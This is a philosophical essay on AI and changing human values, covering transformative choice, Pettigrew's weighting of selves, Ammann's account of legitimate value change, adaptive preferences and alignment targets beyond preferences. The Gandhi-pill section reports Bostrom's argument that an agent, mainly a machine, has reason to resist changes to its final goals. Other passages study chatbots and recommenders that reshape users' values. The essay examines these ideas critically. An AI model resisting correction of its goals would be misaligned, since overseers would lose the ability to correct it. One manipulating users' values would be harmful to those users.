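Go participation figures are harder to interpret. Japan's annual leisure survey counted more than ten million players in the early 1980s and fewer than three million by 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The number has fallen further since, but the decline began a generation earlier, so it can't be blamed on AI.

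Go and chess are the most favourable cases for Suits, because players always took on the difficulty by choice. Machines could therefore surpass them without removing the reason most of them played. This doesn't show that the same would hold for nurses or farmers, whose work people need. Players also still lived in a world that needed people, so they could feel useful at work. No existing example shows what happens to people's desire to play when they have nothing else to do.

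Mathematics is a better test because its results matter outside the activity. Mathematicians have also been through something similar, with a person outdoing them rather than a machine. In the 1970s the American mathematician William Thurston proved theorem after theorem about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. He recalled in a 1994 essay that other mathematicians soon began leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because they heard that he was "cleaning it out". He came to think that his colleagues mostly wanted to understand the subject, though he had supposed they wanted answers, and his papers were hard to learn from. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into explaining how he thought, and many people joined in.

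The complaints in late 2026 about unreadable AI papers suggest that mathematicians still want much the same thing. A machine that explained its proofs well would resolve these complaints, but it would not help someone who wants to find the proof herself. Bostrom told Bi that ignorance might become scarce, and that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later. A mathematician could avoid reading a machine's solution and try to find her own, as people do with crosswords. But she could no longer be first, and she could not keep the problem open while a company was free to publish the answer.

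Most mathematicians can still move to a question that no machine has settled, just as Thurston's colleagues could move to another field. Lee Sedol moved from playing Go to designing board games after he retired. In Bostrom's world, no field would have anything left to discover, so someone who wanted to discover something new would have to give up that desire or be content to rediscover what was already known.

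## Deciding whether to become someone with different values

Suppose Nadia, a mathematician, has always wanted to be the first to prove something important, but machines now prove everything before she can. An AI system offers to change her ambitions through a brain implant, which no existing system could do. Overnight, she would stop wanting to be first and start wanting to understand the machines' proofs and explain them to other people.

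Nadia scores her present life 6 out of 10. She scores life with the implant 4, because it looks to her like giving up, but she knows she would score it 9 after the change. She should refuse if she goes by her present values, but she would be glad to have accepted, because the implant would change the standard she must judge it by.

### Paul's vampires

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who has a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless, but the change is permanent. Vampires gain new senses and great strength, and modern ones drink only the blood of cows and chickens. All the person's friends have become vampires and love it, but they can't explain why to a human, because only a vampire knows what being one is like.

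Paul's argument starts from standard decision theory. To choose rationally, a person multiplies the value she would give each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, so she needs to know those values. Paul adds that in a personal decision, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like to live through it, and that some things can't be known in this way without experiencing them. Someone who had spent her life in a black and white room could read everything about colour and still not know what it is like to see red. Paul thinks the same is true of being a vampire, so a human can't know how much she would value it and can't choose rationally by comparing the two lives.

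This kind of ignorance often matters little. In a talk, Paul described choosing breakfast in Thailand without knowing whether she would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. She could just try it. Becoming a vampire is a harder choice because it would also change what the person cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches something that only experience can teach and changes the person in this way. Her real-life examples include having a first child and, for someone born deaf, getting an implant that makes hearing possible.

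A choice that changes what a person cares about would be a problem even if she knew exactly what the new life was like. Paul imagines a woman who is happy without children, although all the evidence indicates that she would think parenthood far better once she had a child. To get the most satisfaction, she would have to give up her present self for one with different preferences. Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" for this reason (quoted in *Transformative Experience*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

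Nadia's main problem is the change in her preferences. She already has some idea what her new life would be like, because she has explained proofs to students and enjoyed it. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that someone can learn a good deal about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. But Nadia has never explained a proof without wishing that she had found it herself.

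Paul's solution is for Nadia to ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, rather than how much she would enjoy the new life. She can answer the first question with the values she has now.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Richard Pettigrew doubts that this helps. A person can only discover what durian tastes like by eating it, so choosing to discover the taste and choosing to eat the fruit have the same outcomes, and she still doesn't know how valuable they are. He also asks why she should consider only discovery, when she could just as well consider only morality. Curiosity about being cruel, for instance, would be a poor reason to become cruel.

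A wish for discovery also can't help someone choose between two changes. If the system offered Nadia a passion for orchids as an alternative, she would discover something either way. She would learn something even if she refused both, since she has never grown old in a world where machines prove everything.

### Asking people who have already changed

Most people who face a big decision talk to someone who has already made it. They may learn that an experience is good without learning what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa about a box that delights everyone who looks inside. It seems rational to look, even though nobody can describe what they saw.

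Pettigrew shows how to use such reports when people disagree. Suppose 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no reason to think she is unusual would expect to value it at 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. If she values a life without children at 0, she should stay childless.

Paul objects that anyone who decides this way has replaced her own point of view with facts about other people, and so is alienated from the decision. Pettigrew replies that he would consult the statistics only as evidence of how he himself would feel. He seems right, since a patient who looks up survival rates before an operation is still making her own decision. The philosopher Sarah Moss raises the more troublesome objection that a person may not know which statistics apply to her. Most mathematicians who accept the implant might be happy with it, but perhaps not those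 who, like Nadia, have wanted to be first since childhood.

Nadia also has a problem that prospective parents don't. Only people whose ambitions the system has already reshaped can tell her about life with the implant, and it may have made them content with that change too. Even if a thousand customers were delighted, their satisfaction would show only that the implant works, not whether it was worth having. The vampires' advice has a similar weakness, because their preferences are no longer human.

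Being glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor guide to whether it was right, even if nobody engineered the feeling. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months there will be no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and prefer that child to any other. She can correctly predict that she would be glad she hadn't waited, but she should still wait.

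### Working toward a value one doesn't yet have

Paul's human makes one decision, and the bite then changes their values. The philosopher Agnes Callard rejects this picture, according to *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine. She thinks people can come to hold a new value through their own effort, a process she calls aspiration. Parenthood can begin this way too. Thomason explains in another review, also titled *Aspiration*, that people who decide to have a child have often imagined it for a long time and watched how other people's children behave.

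Callard's best-known example is a student in a music class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but she also wants to love music for its own sake, which she doesn't do yet. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She can't say exactly what she expects to find in the music, but she understands enough to think there is something there.

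Callard calls Jane's reason for listening "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she doesn't fully have. The reason appeals to her current desire for the grade, but it also reflects the person she is trying to become. Jane would reject a method that got her the grade without bringing her closer to loving music.

Nadia could aspire in this way if she already suspects that there is something good about explaining a proof well. She could start by explaining one, learn more about what she was trying to value with each attempt, and stop if it disappointed her. An AI system could help by choosing good proofs to start with and pointing out where her explanations fail. With the implant, Nadia would wake up with the new value. She would have agreed to the change, but she would not have brought it about through her own growing understanding of the value.

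That doesn't make the implant wrong. A drug that relieves depression may restore someone's love of music without any effort on her part, and few people would think less of that love. But she would be recovering a value she had once understood, while Nadia would have to trust a description of her new one.

Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside and clearing his mind, so he ran for those reasons until he came to love running itself. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, argues that her aspirants have intellectual respect for what they pursue but no desire for it. If Katsafanas is right, aspiration is easier to explain than Callard thinks, but just as reasonable. Either way, an aspirant needs some reason to begin. If Nadia saw nothing in explaining proofs and had no other reason to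 try it, she could not aspire to love it.

She might still be able to test the implant. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul did, suggested taking them in small, reversible steps, such as living with a partner before marrying. Nadia could ask for an implant that switched itself off after a month. The shutoff would have to be automatic, because the changed Nadia would probably ask to continue. Afterward she would have her old ambitions back and remember what the new ones were like. This would give her the knowledge Paul says she lacks, but it wouldn't settle whether her old or new preferences should count, because she might remember loving the work and still think it a waste of her talent.

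### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew thinks both sets of values should count. He came to the problem through struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. He proposes that a person score each option by the values of each past, present and future self, give every self a weight, and choose the option with the highest weighted average.

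To apply this to Nadia, leave out her past selves for now. Let w be the weight of her future self, so that her present self has a weight of 1 − w. If she refuses the implant, she keeps her values, and the score is 6 whatever w is. If she accepts it, the score is:

(1 − w) × 4 + w × 9 = 4 + 5w

This is more than 6 only if w is above 0.4. If both selves have a weight of 0.5, changing scores 6.5 and she should accept. If her future self has a weight of only 0.3, changing scores 5.5 and she should refuse.

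Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between working as a conservation officer, which would suit her now, and joining the police. Research suggests that police training itself leads people to value conformity more, so she would probably come to like a job she would now find frustrating. With the scores Pettigrew gives her, she should join the police only if she gives her future self a weight above 0.25.

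The right weight is hard to determine. Nadia might decide that every year of her adult life counts equally. If she has wanted to be first for 20 years and expects to live another 30, her future self has a weight of 30/50, or 0.6, and she should accept. If she has wanted it for 40 years and has 20 left, the weight is only a third, and she should refuse. This assumes that her past selves would have given the same scores as her present one. She might reasonably doubt that her age should decide the answer. She also has to use her present values to choose a method of weighting, although the changed Nadia might prefer another.

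The scores also have to measure the same thing. The changed Nadia might just give higher marks. If her 9 were worth only 6.5 on today's scale, the weight would have to be above 0.8.

Pettigrew shows that his rule can also give different answers depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. In one example, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. He then divides adoption into two outcomes, one in which Sophie is an introvert and one in which she is an extrovert. He expects to grow fonder of whichever personality he comes to think more likely, and in some futures he guesses wrong. With equal weights, the score for adopting falls to 0. His solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. This would be difficult for Nadia, who may not know what she would care about after changing.

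If all of a person's selves have equal weight, she may do best by becoming easily pleased. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose a woman lives in an oppressive society that her past and present selves both score 2. She could reform it into one that her past, present and future selves would all score 6, or she could leave it alone and learn to love it. On this weighting, and if scores have no upper limit, she should learn to love it whenever her future self would score it above 14. Pettigrew thinks this choice would be intolerable.

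AI could make the Stoic objection a practical problem. The hypothetical reading app made Sam easier to please, and the system that reshapes Nadia could go much further. If it could make her score any life at 100, a future weight of just over 0.02 would be enough to justify the change. Limiting scores to 10 would help, but a weight above a third would still be enough.

Pettigrew's remedy is to give a self less weight the further its values are from the person's present ones. He applies this to Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. The more strongly the older Fernando wants this, the further his values are from the younger man's and the less they count, so the younger Fernando can make the commitment. But this remedy works better against sudden changes than gradual ones. If the system altered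 Nadia's ambitions slightly every month, she would always have little reason to discount the next month's values, because they would be close to her current ones.

### Why Gandhi would refuse the pill

Another view gives no weight to the values a person would acquire. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent generally has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent drops when it finds a better means. Bostrom was writing mainly about machines, but Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the same idea with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took the pill, so he refuses it, however much he would enjoy killing afterwards.

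On this view Nadia should refuse the implant, because by her present values accepting it scores 4 and refusing scores 6. But the argument is weaker for her than for Gandhi, whose refusal saves lives. If machines prove everything first, Nadia will fail whether or not she keeps trying, so keeping her goal won't help her achieve it. She needs some other reason to refuse, such as valuing the attempt for its own sake.

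The argument also applies to bad goals. A farmer who believed in slavery would have the same kind of reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to free his slaves. Whether refusing would be a mistake depends on whether desires themselves can be mistaken. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* contrasts followers of Hume, who think that learning about the world should change how people pursue their desires but not the desires themselves, with followers of Kant, who think some things are worth wanting and that knowledge should lead rational beings to want them. If the Kantians are right, someone who protects all her goals from change may be protecting mistaken ones.

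People often welcome changes to their goals. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake, though she doesn't particularly like children now. She may already want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, and could come to do so by spending more time with a friend who seems to balance the two well. Both have second-order desires, so changing serves a goal they already have. Bostrom adds that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, or have goals that conflict. Nadia might realise that she wanted to be first mainly because she wanted people to understand something new. The implant would then help her do what she had wanted all along, and she would no longer score the new life 4.

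A person might also accept a large change in small steps. Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money, so he might accept. But he would then be slightly less reluctant to take the next pill.

Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who takes precautions against this kind of change. He signs a document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he loses his ideals and asks her to. Parfit thought she should keep her promise. Nadia could similarly let the system change her a little at a time and give a friend the power to stop it at an agreed point. The friend might then have to refuse Nadia when she was happier than ever and wanted to continue.

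## Which changes of values are legitimate

Nadia's friend would find her job easier if she knew what makes a change of values acceptable. She can't judge by Nadia's happiness, because the system produces that too. She also can't always side with a person's old values, since a slave-owner could ask a friend to guard his old values in the same way.

Nora Ammann argued in 2023 that people should judge a change in values by how it came about. Her series of LessWrong posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values change. She concludes that designers have to avoid building systems that change people's values illegitimately or that prevent legitimate changes. She gave a shorter version, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*,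 at a machine-learning workshop the same year.

The chatbot experiments give the third premise some support, at least for small changes over a few weeks. The second premise is harder to defend, because it requires a way to tell the two kinds of change apart.

### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. One of them, Daniel, is bored by it at first but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he loves it. Another, Elsa, joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what happened to Daniel. Since both now love the same music, the objection can't be to the value itself.

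Finley's case is less clear. Finley had no view about jazz until a recommender system began showing them videos about it, and within weeks they were obsessed. Unlike Daniel, Finley didn't set out to learn anything, and the company behind the recommender cared more about its income than about broadening anyone's taste. But nobody coerced Finley. Ammann thinks this change is partly legitimate and partly not.

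Ammann suggests that the main difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how a government came to power and how it makes decisions. Just as an elected government can legitimately pass a foolish law, a person can legitimately come to hold a bad value. An illegitimate process can also produce a harmless value, such as Elsa's love of jazz. Ammann calls her account provisional and says she still wants to test it on parenting and education.

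Some readers doubted that anyone could separate legitimate changes of values from illegitimate ones. One pointed out that people take on the values of almost every social group they join. They may start by pretending, but pretending is hard to keep up, so they come to hold the values sincerely. Another blamed powerful people for many existing values, such as the nationalism that leaders stir up before a war, or the desire for a successful career beyond what the money and the work are worth. Ammann agreed, and added that nobody can step outside their own culture to judge such changes.

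A harder objection concerns people who restrict their future selves. A commenter returned to the example in which Gandhi is paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill. Suppose he first signs a legal agreement that limits what he may do later. After taking the pill, he wants to be free of the agreement and can't be. He arranged this knowingly, so in one sense he determined his own future, but in another he gave up the power to do so. The commenter didn't know whether this was legitimate, and Ammann's account doesn't settle it.

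How long the restriction lasts seems to matter. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party will want them back at midnight, but he will have learned nothing new by then. Parfit's Russian nobleman restricts himself for decades, and by the time he asks his wife to cancel the document, he might have discovered a good reason to do so, such as a better way to help the peasants.

Another commenter thought that some changes are acceptable even if nobody can stop them halfway, just as it can be sensible to cross a hanging bridge on which stopping would be dangerous. Ammann sees the appeal of this argument and accepts that her view would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She would still keep the requirement because she thinks giving it up risks much worse outcomes.

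### How a system could prevent a change

An AI assistant that knew Daniel had slept through a concert might never mention jazz to him again. It would serve his existing tastes, but he might never acquire a taste for jazz. Ammann argues that this can wrong a person too. People have often been mistaken about what is worth caring about, so they need room to change their minds, as Mill argued about opinions.

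Ammann explains the danger with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When people express a value as a number, they pay attention to whatever the number measures and stop noticing the rest. A school that ranks pupils by their grades may gradually lose sight of curiosity, which grades leave out. Ammann thinks AI would make this worse. A person reading job applications may come across an unusual one and realise that the firm needs something nobody there had thought of. Software that applies the firm's existing criteria more accurately is less likely to prompt that discovery.

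However, an assistant that fails to suggest jazz doesn't stop Daniel from going to another concert. The charge that such systems prevent people's values from changing becomes serious only if people find most of what they read, hear and do through them. A designer could reduce the problem quite easily by having the assistant suggest something unfamiliar now and then, though this would also influence what people come to value.

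### Four tests and four cases

Self-determination is only one possible test. People also defend a change of values by saying that the person was glad of it afterwards, agreed to it beforehand, had reasons for it, or was not manipulated. These four tests give different results in cases less clear-cut than the cult.

Helen is an atheist whose son dies. Neighbours from a church bring her meals for months. She starts going to services with them, and two years later she believes in God and gives the church a tenth of her income.

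When Leo starts school at five, he cares mainly about getting his own turn. His teachers praise him when he shares and scold him when he grabs. At fifteen he cares about fairness, even toward people he will never meet.

The third case comes from *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel. The state gives babies of the Delta caste electric shocks when they crawl toward books and flowers. One of these babies grows into a man who hates books, does simple work and is thoroughly content.

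Colin thinks that immigrants are thieves and that people should keep to their own kind. He asks a chatbot to help him decline a dinner invitation from the immigrant family next door. The chatbot shows him crime figures for his area, asks what he has seen for himself and suggests that he go. He goes, and within a few months he has lost his prejudice.

| | Glad of it afterwards | Agreed beforehand | Open to reasons | No manipulation |
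|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's conversion | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Leo's education | Yes | Had no view | Not at first | Yes, unless praise counts |
| The Delta's conditioning | Yes | Had no view | No | No |
| Colin's loss of prejudice | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the definition |

#### Being glad of it afterwards

The Delta's conditioning passes this test because it was designed to make him content. Kanwal and Tran include a version of the test, but only as one of their five constraints.

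Records of real conversations show that regret is only sometimes a useful sign that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who sent messages that a chatbot had written for them, often to a partner, and soon regretted it, some saying "it wasn't me". Other people adopted false beliefs that the chatbot had supported and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or moving house. Most of them kept those beliefs afterward. A person can regret a message because they still judge it by the outlook they had before, but if their outlook has changed, they may not see anything to regret. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that researchers rated as riskier, though only some users leave ratings, so this may not hold for everyone.

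One remedy is to tell people how the change came about and then ask them again. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that AI systems with more power over people's preferences should face stronger requirements for disclosure, endorsement on reflection, ways to contest and reverse the influence, and separate measures of well-being. Disclosure might well help Elsa, who could be horrified to learn what was in her tea. It wouldn't help in Huxley's world, because the state has raised people to approve of conditioning, so they would approve of their own. The novel opens with a director showing students how the conditioning works, and they eagerly take notes.

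A good change can also fail the test. A student who learns from her teacher how farms treat animals might no longer be able to enjoy her grandmother's cooking, and might sometimes wish she had never found out. Few people would think the teacher had wronged her.

#### Agreeing beforehand

Asking people before changing their values would protect Elsa if the cult had to describe its methods, but it would also protect Colin's prejudice. He agreed to get help with a note, but he would have refused an offer to change his opinion of his neighbours. Helen would have been appalled by the thought of joining a church when her son was alive. If people had to approve each change using the values it would replace, they could rarely lose a value they were sure of, however bad it was.

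Consenting to something also doesn't mean consenting to all its effects. Elsa may have gone freely to the first few meetings. One of Ammann's commenters imagined someone who willingly takes an antidepressant and develops schizophrenia from a rare reaction. The patient agreed to take the drug but not to what it did. Anyone who chooses to become one of Paul's vampires is in a similar position.

The limits of prior consent as a test are clearest with children. At five, Leo had no opinion about whether to become a person who values fairness, and the Delta in Huxley's nursery was eight months old. Neither child could consent beforehand, so the test can't distinguish a good school from the nursery.

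#### Being open to reasons

A process that changes someone's values is open to reasons if the person can weigh evidence and arguments, and if different evidence and arguments would have led them to different values. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose, with Socratic philosophy. It treats Socratic philosophy as the only general method so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy.

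This test gives the right answer about Colin and the Delta. If the local crime figures had been as bad as Colin thought, he might have kept his opinion. The shocks would have had the same effect on the Delta whatever the facts about books were.

It is too strict for much of what people value most. No argument could have shown Daniel that jazz was worth loving; he had to listen to it. Callard's account of aspiration tries to explain how someone like him can still have a reason to do so. Leo learned to share through habit and praise long before he could follow an argument for it, which is how Aristotle thought moral education had to begin. Helen might say that her neighbours' kindness was evidence for their faith, but she might now be a Muslim if equally kind neighbours had come from a mosque.

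The same problem affects people who do respond to arguments. In their experiment, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for a particular moral theory, and people moved toward that theory. Everyone was open to reasons, but they ended up with different views because someone else had chosen the reasons they heard.

#### Absence of manipulation

Almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't manipulate people, but not on what counts as manipulation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a statement of values that allows influence through evidence, demonstration and sound argument, but not through psychological weaknesses, and treats presenting counterevidence as a way of respecting people. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, is stricter about attempts to change users' values. An assistant loses three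 points if it uses subtle tactics to steer users away from a value they have stated, for example by offering counterarguments they didn't ask for.

Colin's chatbot would do well by one standard and perhaps badly by the other. *HumanAgencyBench* also deducts seven points from an assistant that doesn't point out a factual mistake. So the assistant should correct Colin's claim that immigrants are thieves, but shouldn't argue with his view that people ought to keep to their own kind. This rule is reasonable for a disagreement about religion but hard to apply to a prejudice. Colin may believe the false claim partly because it supports the value, and correcting the claim may weaken the value whether or not the assistant intends it.

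Helen's case is also unclear because the neighbours who helped her when she was grieving may have hoped that she would join them. Their kindness begins to look like pressure if they would have stopped bringing her meals when she declined, but not if they would have continued, although it might have affected her just as much either way.

The test also overlooks changes that nobody intended. Like Sam's reading app, Finley's recommender could have changed a user's tastes without anyone planning it.

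#### What separates a school from Huxley's nursery

Ammann's own test works better for the adults. Helen could have stopped going to church and Colin could have closed the chat, while Elsa's cult worked hard to stop her from leaving. But the test doesn't distinguish Leo's school from the Delta's nursery, because neither child could leave.

The clearest difference between Leo and the Delta is whether they could later question the values they were given. School taught Leo to read and argue, so at fifteen he can question what his teachers told him about fairness, whereas the shocks put the Delta off the books that might have led him to object. For children, then, a reasonable test is whether their upbringing leaves them able to revise the values it gave them. A school that taught fairness but punished every question about it would do badly on this test, even if its pupils turned out kind.

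This test would be too strict for adults' choices about their own lives. A monk who takes lifelong vows makes it harder to change his mind later, as does the nobleman who signs his document, and most people think the monk is entitled to do so. The test works better as a limit on what people, and the systems they build, may do to others.

### The fox and the grapes

Some changes look wrong even though nobody set out to change anyone's values. The philosopher Jon Elster's main example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes, so he concludes that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. Elster called this an adaptive preference. The fox's desire fades without his choosing or noticing it, because it is unpleasant to want what one can't have.

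Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, someone who keeps the grapes out of reach does the fox no harm, since he no longer wants them. By the same standard, a government could improve its record by making people want less.

Strictly speaking, the fox in the fable has changed a belief, since he now thinks the grapes taste bad. His preference would have changed if he believed they were sweet and still had no appetite for them. If someone lowered the branch and he ate the grapes at once, that would show his indifference depended on not being able to reach them. Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse in this way, while preferences acquired through experience usually last.

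Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see that their situation could be better. Nussbaum concluded that a government can't decide what people are owed just by asking what they want. She proposed a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, including good health and an education.

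Her example also counts against leaving people's preferences alone. The programme changed what the women wanted, and they hadn't asked for that.

But adjusting to limits can also be wise. Elster himself made an exception for people who deliberately shape their desires to fit what they can't change, as the Stoics advised. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that talking about adaptive preferences can be unjust to disabled people. Many say they are happy with their lives as they are, and others dismiss this as sour grapes. Everyone's preferences are partly fitted to their circumstances, so we can't conclude from the fit alone that something has gone wrong.

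A useful question is whether the person still thinks what they gave up was worth having. A sixty-year-old who no longer hopes to be a champion sprinter needn't believe that sprinting is pointless. Nadia would resemble the fox if she came to say that being first to a proof had never mattered. She would be adjusting well if she said that it had mattered but was no longer possible, and that explaining proofs was also worth doing.

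It also matters whether anyone could remove the limit. Nobody can make the sprinter young again, but a government could have supplied the women's village with water. The limits that AI places on people would often be removable, because companies and governments decide which work to hand to machines. A chatbot might comfort a translator who has lost her job and help her to want other things. This could be kind, but the company that sold the translation software would also benefit if she stopped complaining.

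### Serving something other than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses such cases to argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for AI. A preference doesn't show why someone ranks one option above another, and the paper argues that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons.

They divide a decision into three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, tries to weigh the values against each other, and then chooses. The weighing may fail. Someone choosing between being poor in a democracy and moving to a rich country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. A system that always assumed she had a preference would attribute one to her that she doesn't have.

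An AI system could instead serve informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew more and thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It would work for Colin if his dislike of his neighbours rested entirely on false beliefs about crime. It doesn't work when values themselves change through drift, choice or an oppressive environment, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Nadia, for example, would know the same facts before and after the implant.

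They propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant. It would not assume it knew what someone wanted, and it would admit that some choices have no best answer. It would allow people's values to grow through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, choice and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It would also respect other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wanted to hurt someone in anger. They want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on these standards.

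They think developers already do something like this without saying so. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than say what they would want for themselves. Tomašev and colleagues take up this reading in their own account of alignment.

The word "acceptable" is the weak point, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann's work to explain it, and her account is unfinished. A good assistant would still need an answer to her question. Agreement among everyone affected doesn't guarantee a good answer either, since Huxley's citizens would happily agree to the rules of the nurseries that raised them. Still, a role can be useful before philosophers have settled everything about it. Teachers follow rules such as not recruiting pupils to a political party, and nobody first had to decide whether a pupil's earlier or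 later values should count.

Most technical research had not moved in this direction by 2024. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. The reviewers also judged that 53% treated values as unchanging, but this figure is unreliable because pairs of reviewers agreed on that question only about half the time. The sample ends too early to show whether *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* has changed anything.

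*Position* (2026), a workshop paper written in reply, agrees that preferences are the wrong target but rejects negotiating everything. It argues that even coherent and widely shared preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that AI systems should, as a fixed minimum, be competent, accurate, honest and lawful. Only conventions and trade-offs that respect this minimum would vary between groups of people.

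A fixed minimum would stop a chatbot from confirming Colin's false beliefs, whatever his neighbourhood thought of immigrants. But it wouldn't be enough to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. A chatbot could obey the law, say only true things, and still change a user's values a lot by choosing which true things to mention. Lawfulness is also a poor guide where the law is unjust, as it was when helping slaves to escape was a crime.

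Other philosophers have argued about who would control an assistant that helps people change. Benjamin Lang has proposed personalised AI advisers that would help users become the people they hope to be. Queloz objected that anyone with more power than the users could use such advisers to manipulate them. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that his design should rule out third-party interference if developers follow it. This is true, but a company that sells advertising would have a strong reason not to follow it, and a user who was slowly coming to want what the advertisers sold might think the adviser was working well.

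## Whether changes in values can be anticipated

People could guard against an adviser like that more easily if they knew in advance what it might lead its users to want. Danaher has proposed studying such possibilities systematically, which he calls axiological futurism. He thinks this is worth doing regardless of one's moral views. People who suspect that some present values are mistaken may want to know which changes would be improvements, while anyone confident in present values should want to know what threatens them.

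### Mapping the possibilities

Danaher starts from the "axiological possibility space", the set of all possible value systems. The parts of a value system can vary independently, so the set is enormous. It even includes a system in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. A society's values determine its position in this space, and the society moves when its values change.

Danaher divides the causes of changes in values into intellectual and material drivers. An intellectual driver is a change in how people think, as when an argument exposes an inconsistency in their values or someone they admire sets an example. A material driver is a change in how people live, often because of a new technology. He doubts that either works alone. Abolitionists argued against slavery, for instance, but Danaher thinks it was probably not a coincidence that abolition came after machines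 had begun to replace some slave labour.

He suggests logical, causal and collective methods for exploring the space. Logical methods lay out the different forms a value could take, as the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini did for political freedom. Theories of freedom differ on whether people are made unfree only by actual interference or also by possible interference, and on whether all interference counts or only unjustified interference. Combining the two distinctions gives four ideas of freedom, which can classify the same person differently. A woman whose AI assistant could block her purchases but never has is free if only actual interference matters, but may not be if possible interference matters too. Researchers can also plot several values at once, such as freedom, equality and well-being, and may find some combinations impossible.

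Causal methods are used to identify what moves a society from one value system to another. Nobody can run an experiment on a whole civilisation, so Danaher relies on history, small experiments and comparisons between societies. Comparisons are especially useful where some people already live with a technology that others will get later. For example, Japan uses robots more widely than most Western countries do, and poor communities live under more algorithmic surveillance than rich ones. The chatbot experiments are also a causal method. Danaher warns that any such study can cover only a few changes and causes.

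Collective methods help people from different fields think together. A lone forecaster tends to follow one technology, such as surveillance, and treat everything else as fixed. But in a group, one member may dominate while others keep quiet. Danaher and his colleagues tried to avoid this when they planned research on how technology might change government. They had people propose as many ideas as possible, then discuss and criticise them before agreeing on a list of questions.

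### A triangle of intelligences

Danaher tried this approach on the coming decades. Morris explained values by how societies capture energy, but Danaher looks at which kind of intelligence societies favour. By intelligence he means the ability to solve problems in different environments.

| Kind of intelligence favoured | Technologies that strengthen it | Values Danaher expects |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Tools, and drugs or implants that make a person more capable | Freedom, self-reliance, responsibility for one's own fate, moral equality |
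| Collective | Communication networks | Solidarity, cohesion, common ownership, the common good |
| Artificial | AI and robots | Leisure, play, pleasure, abundance |

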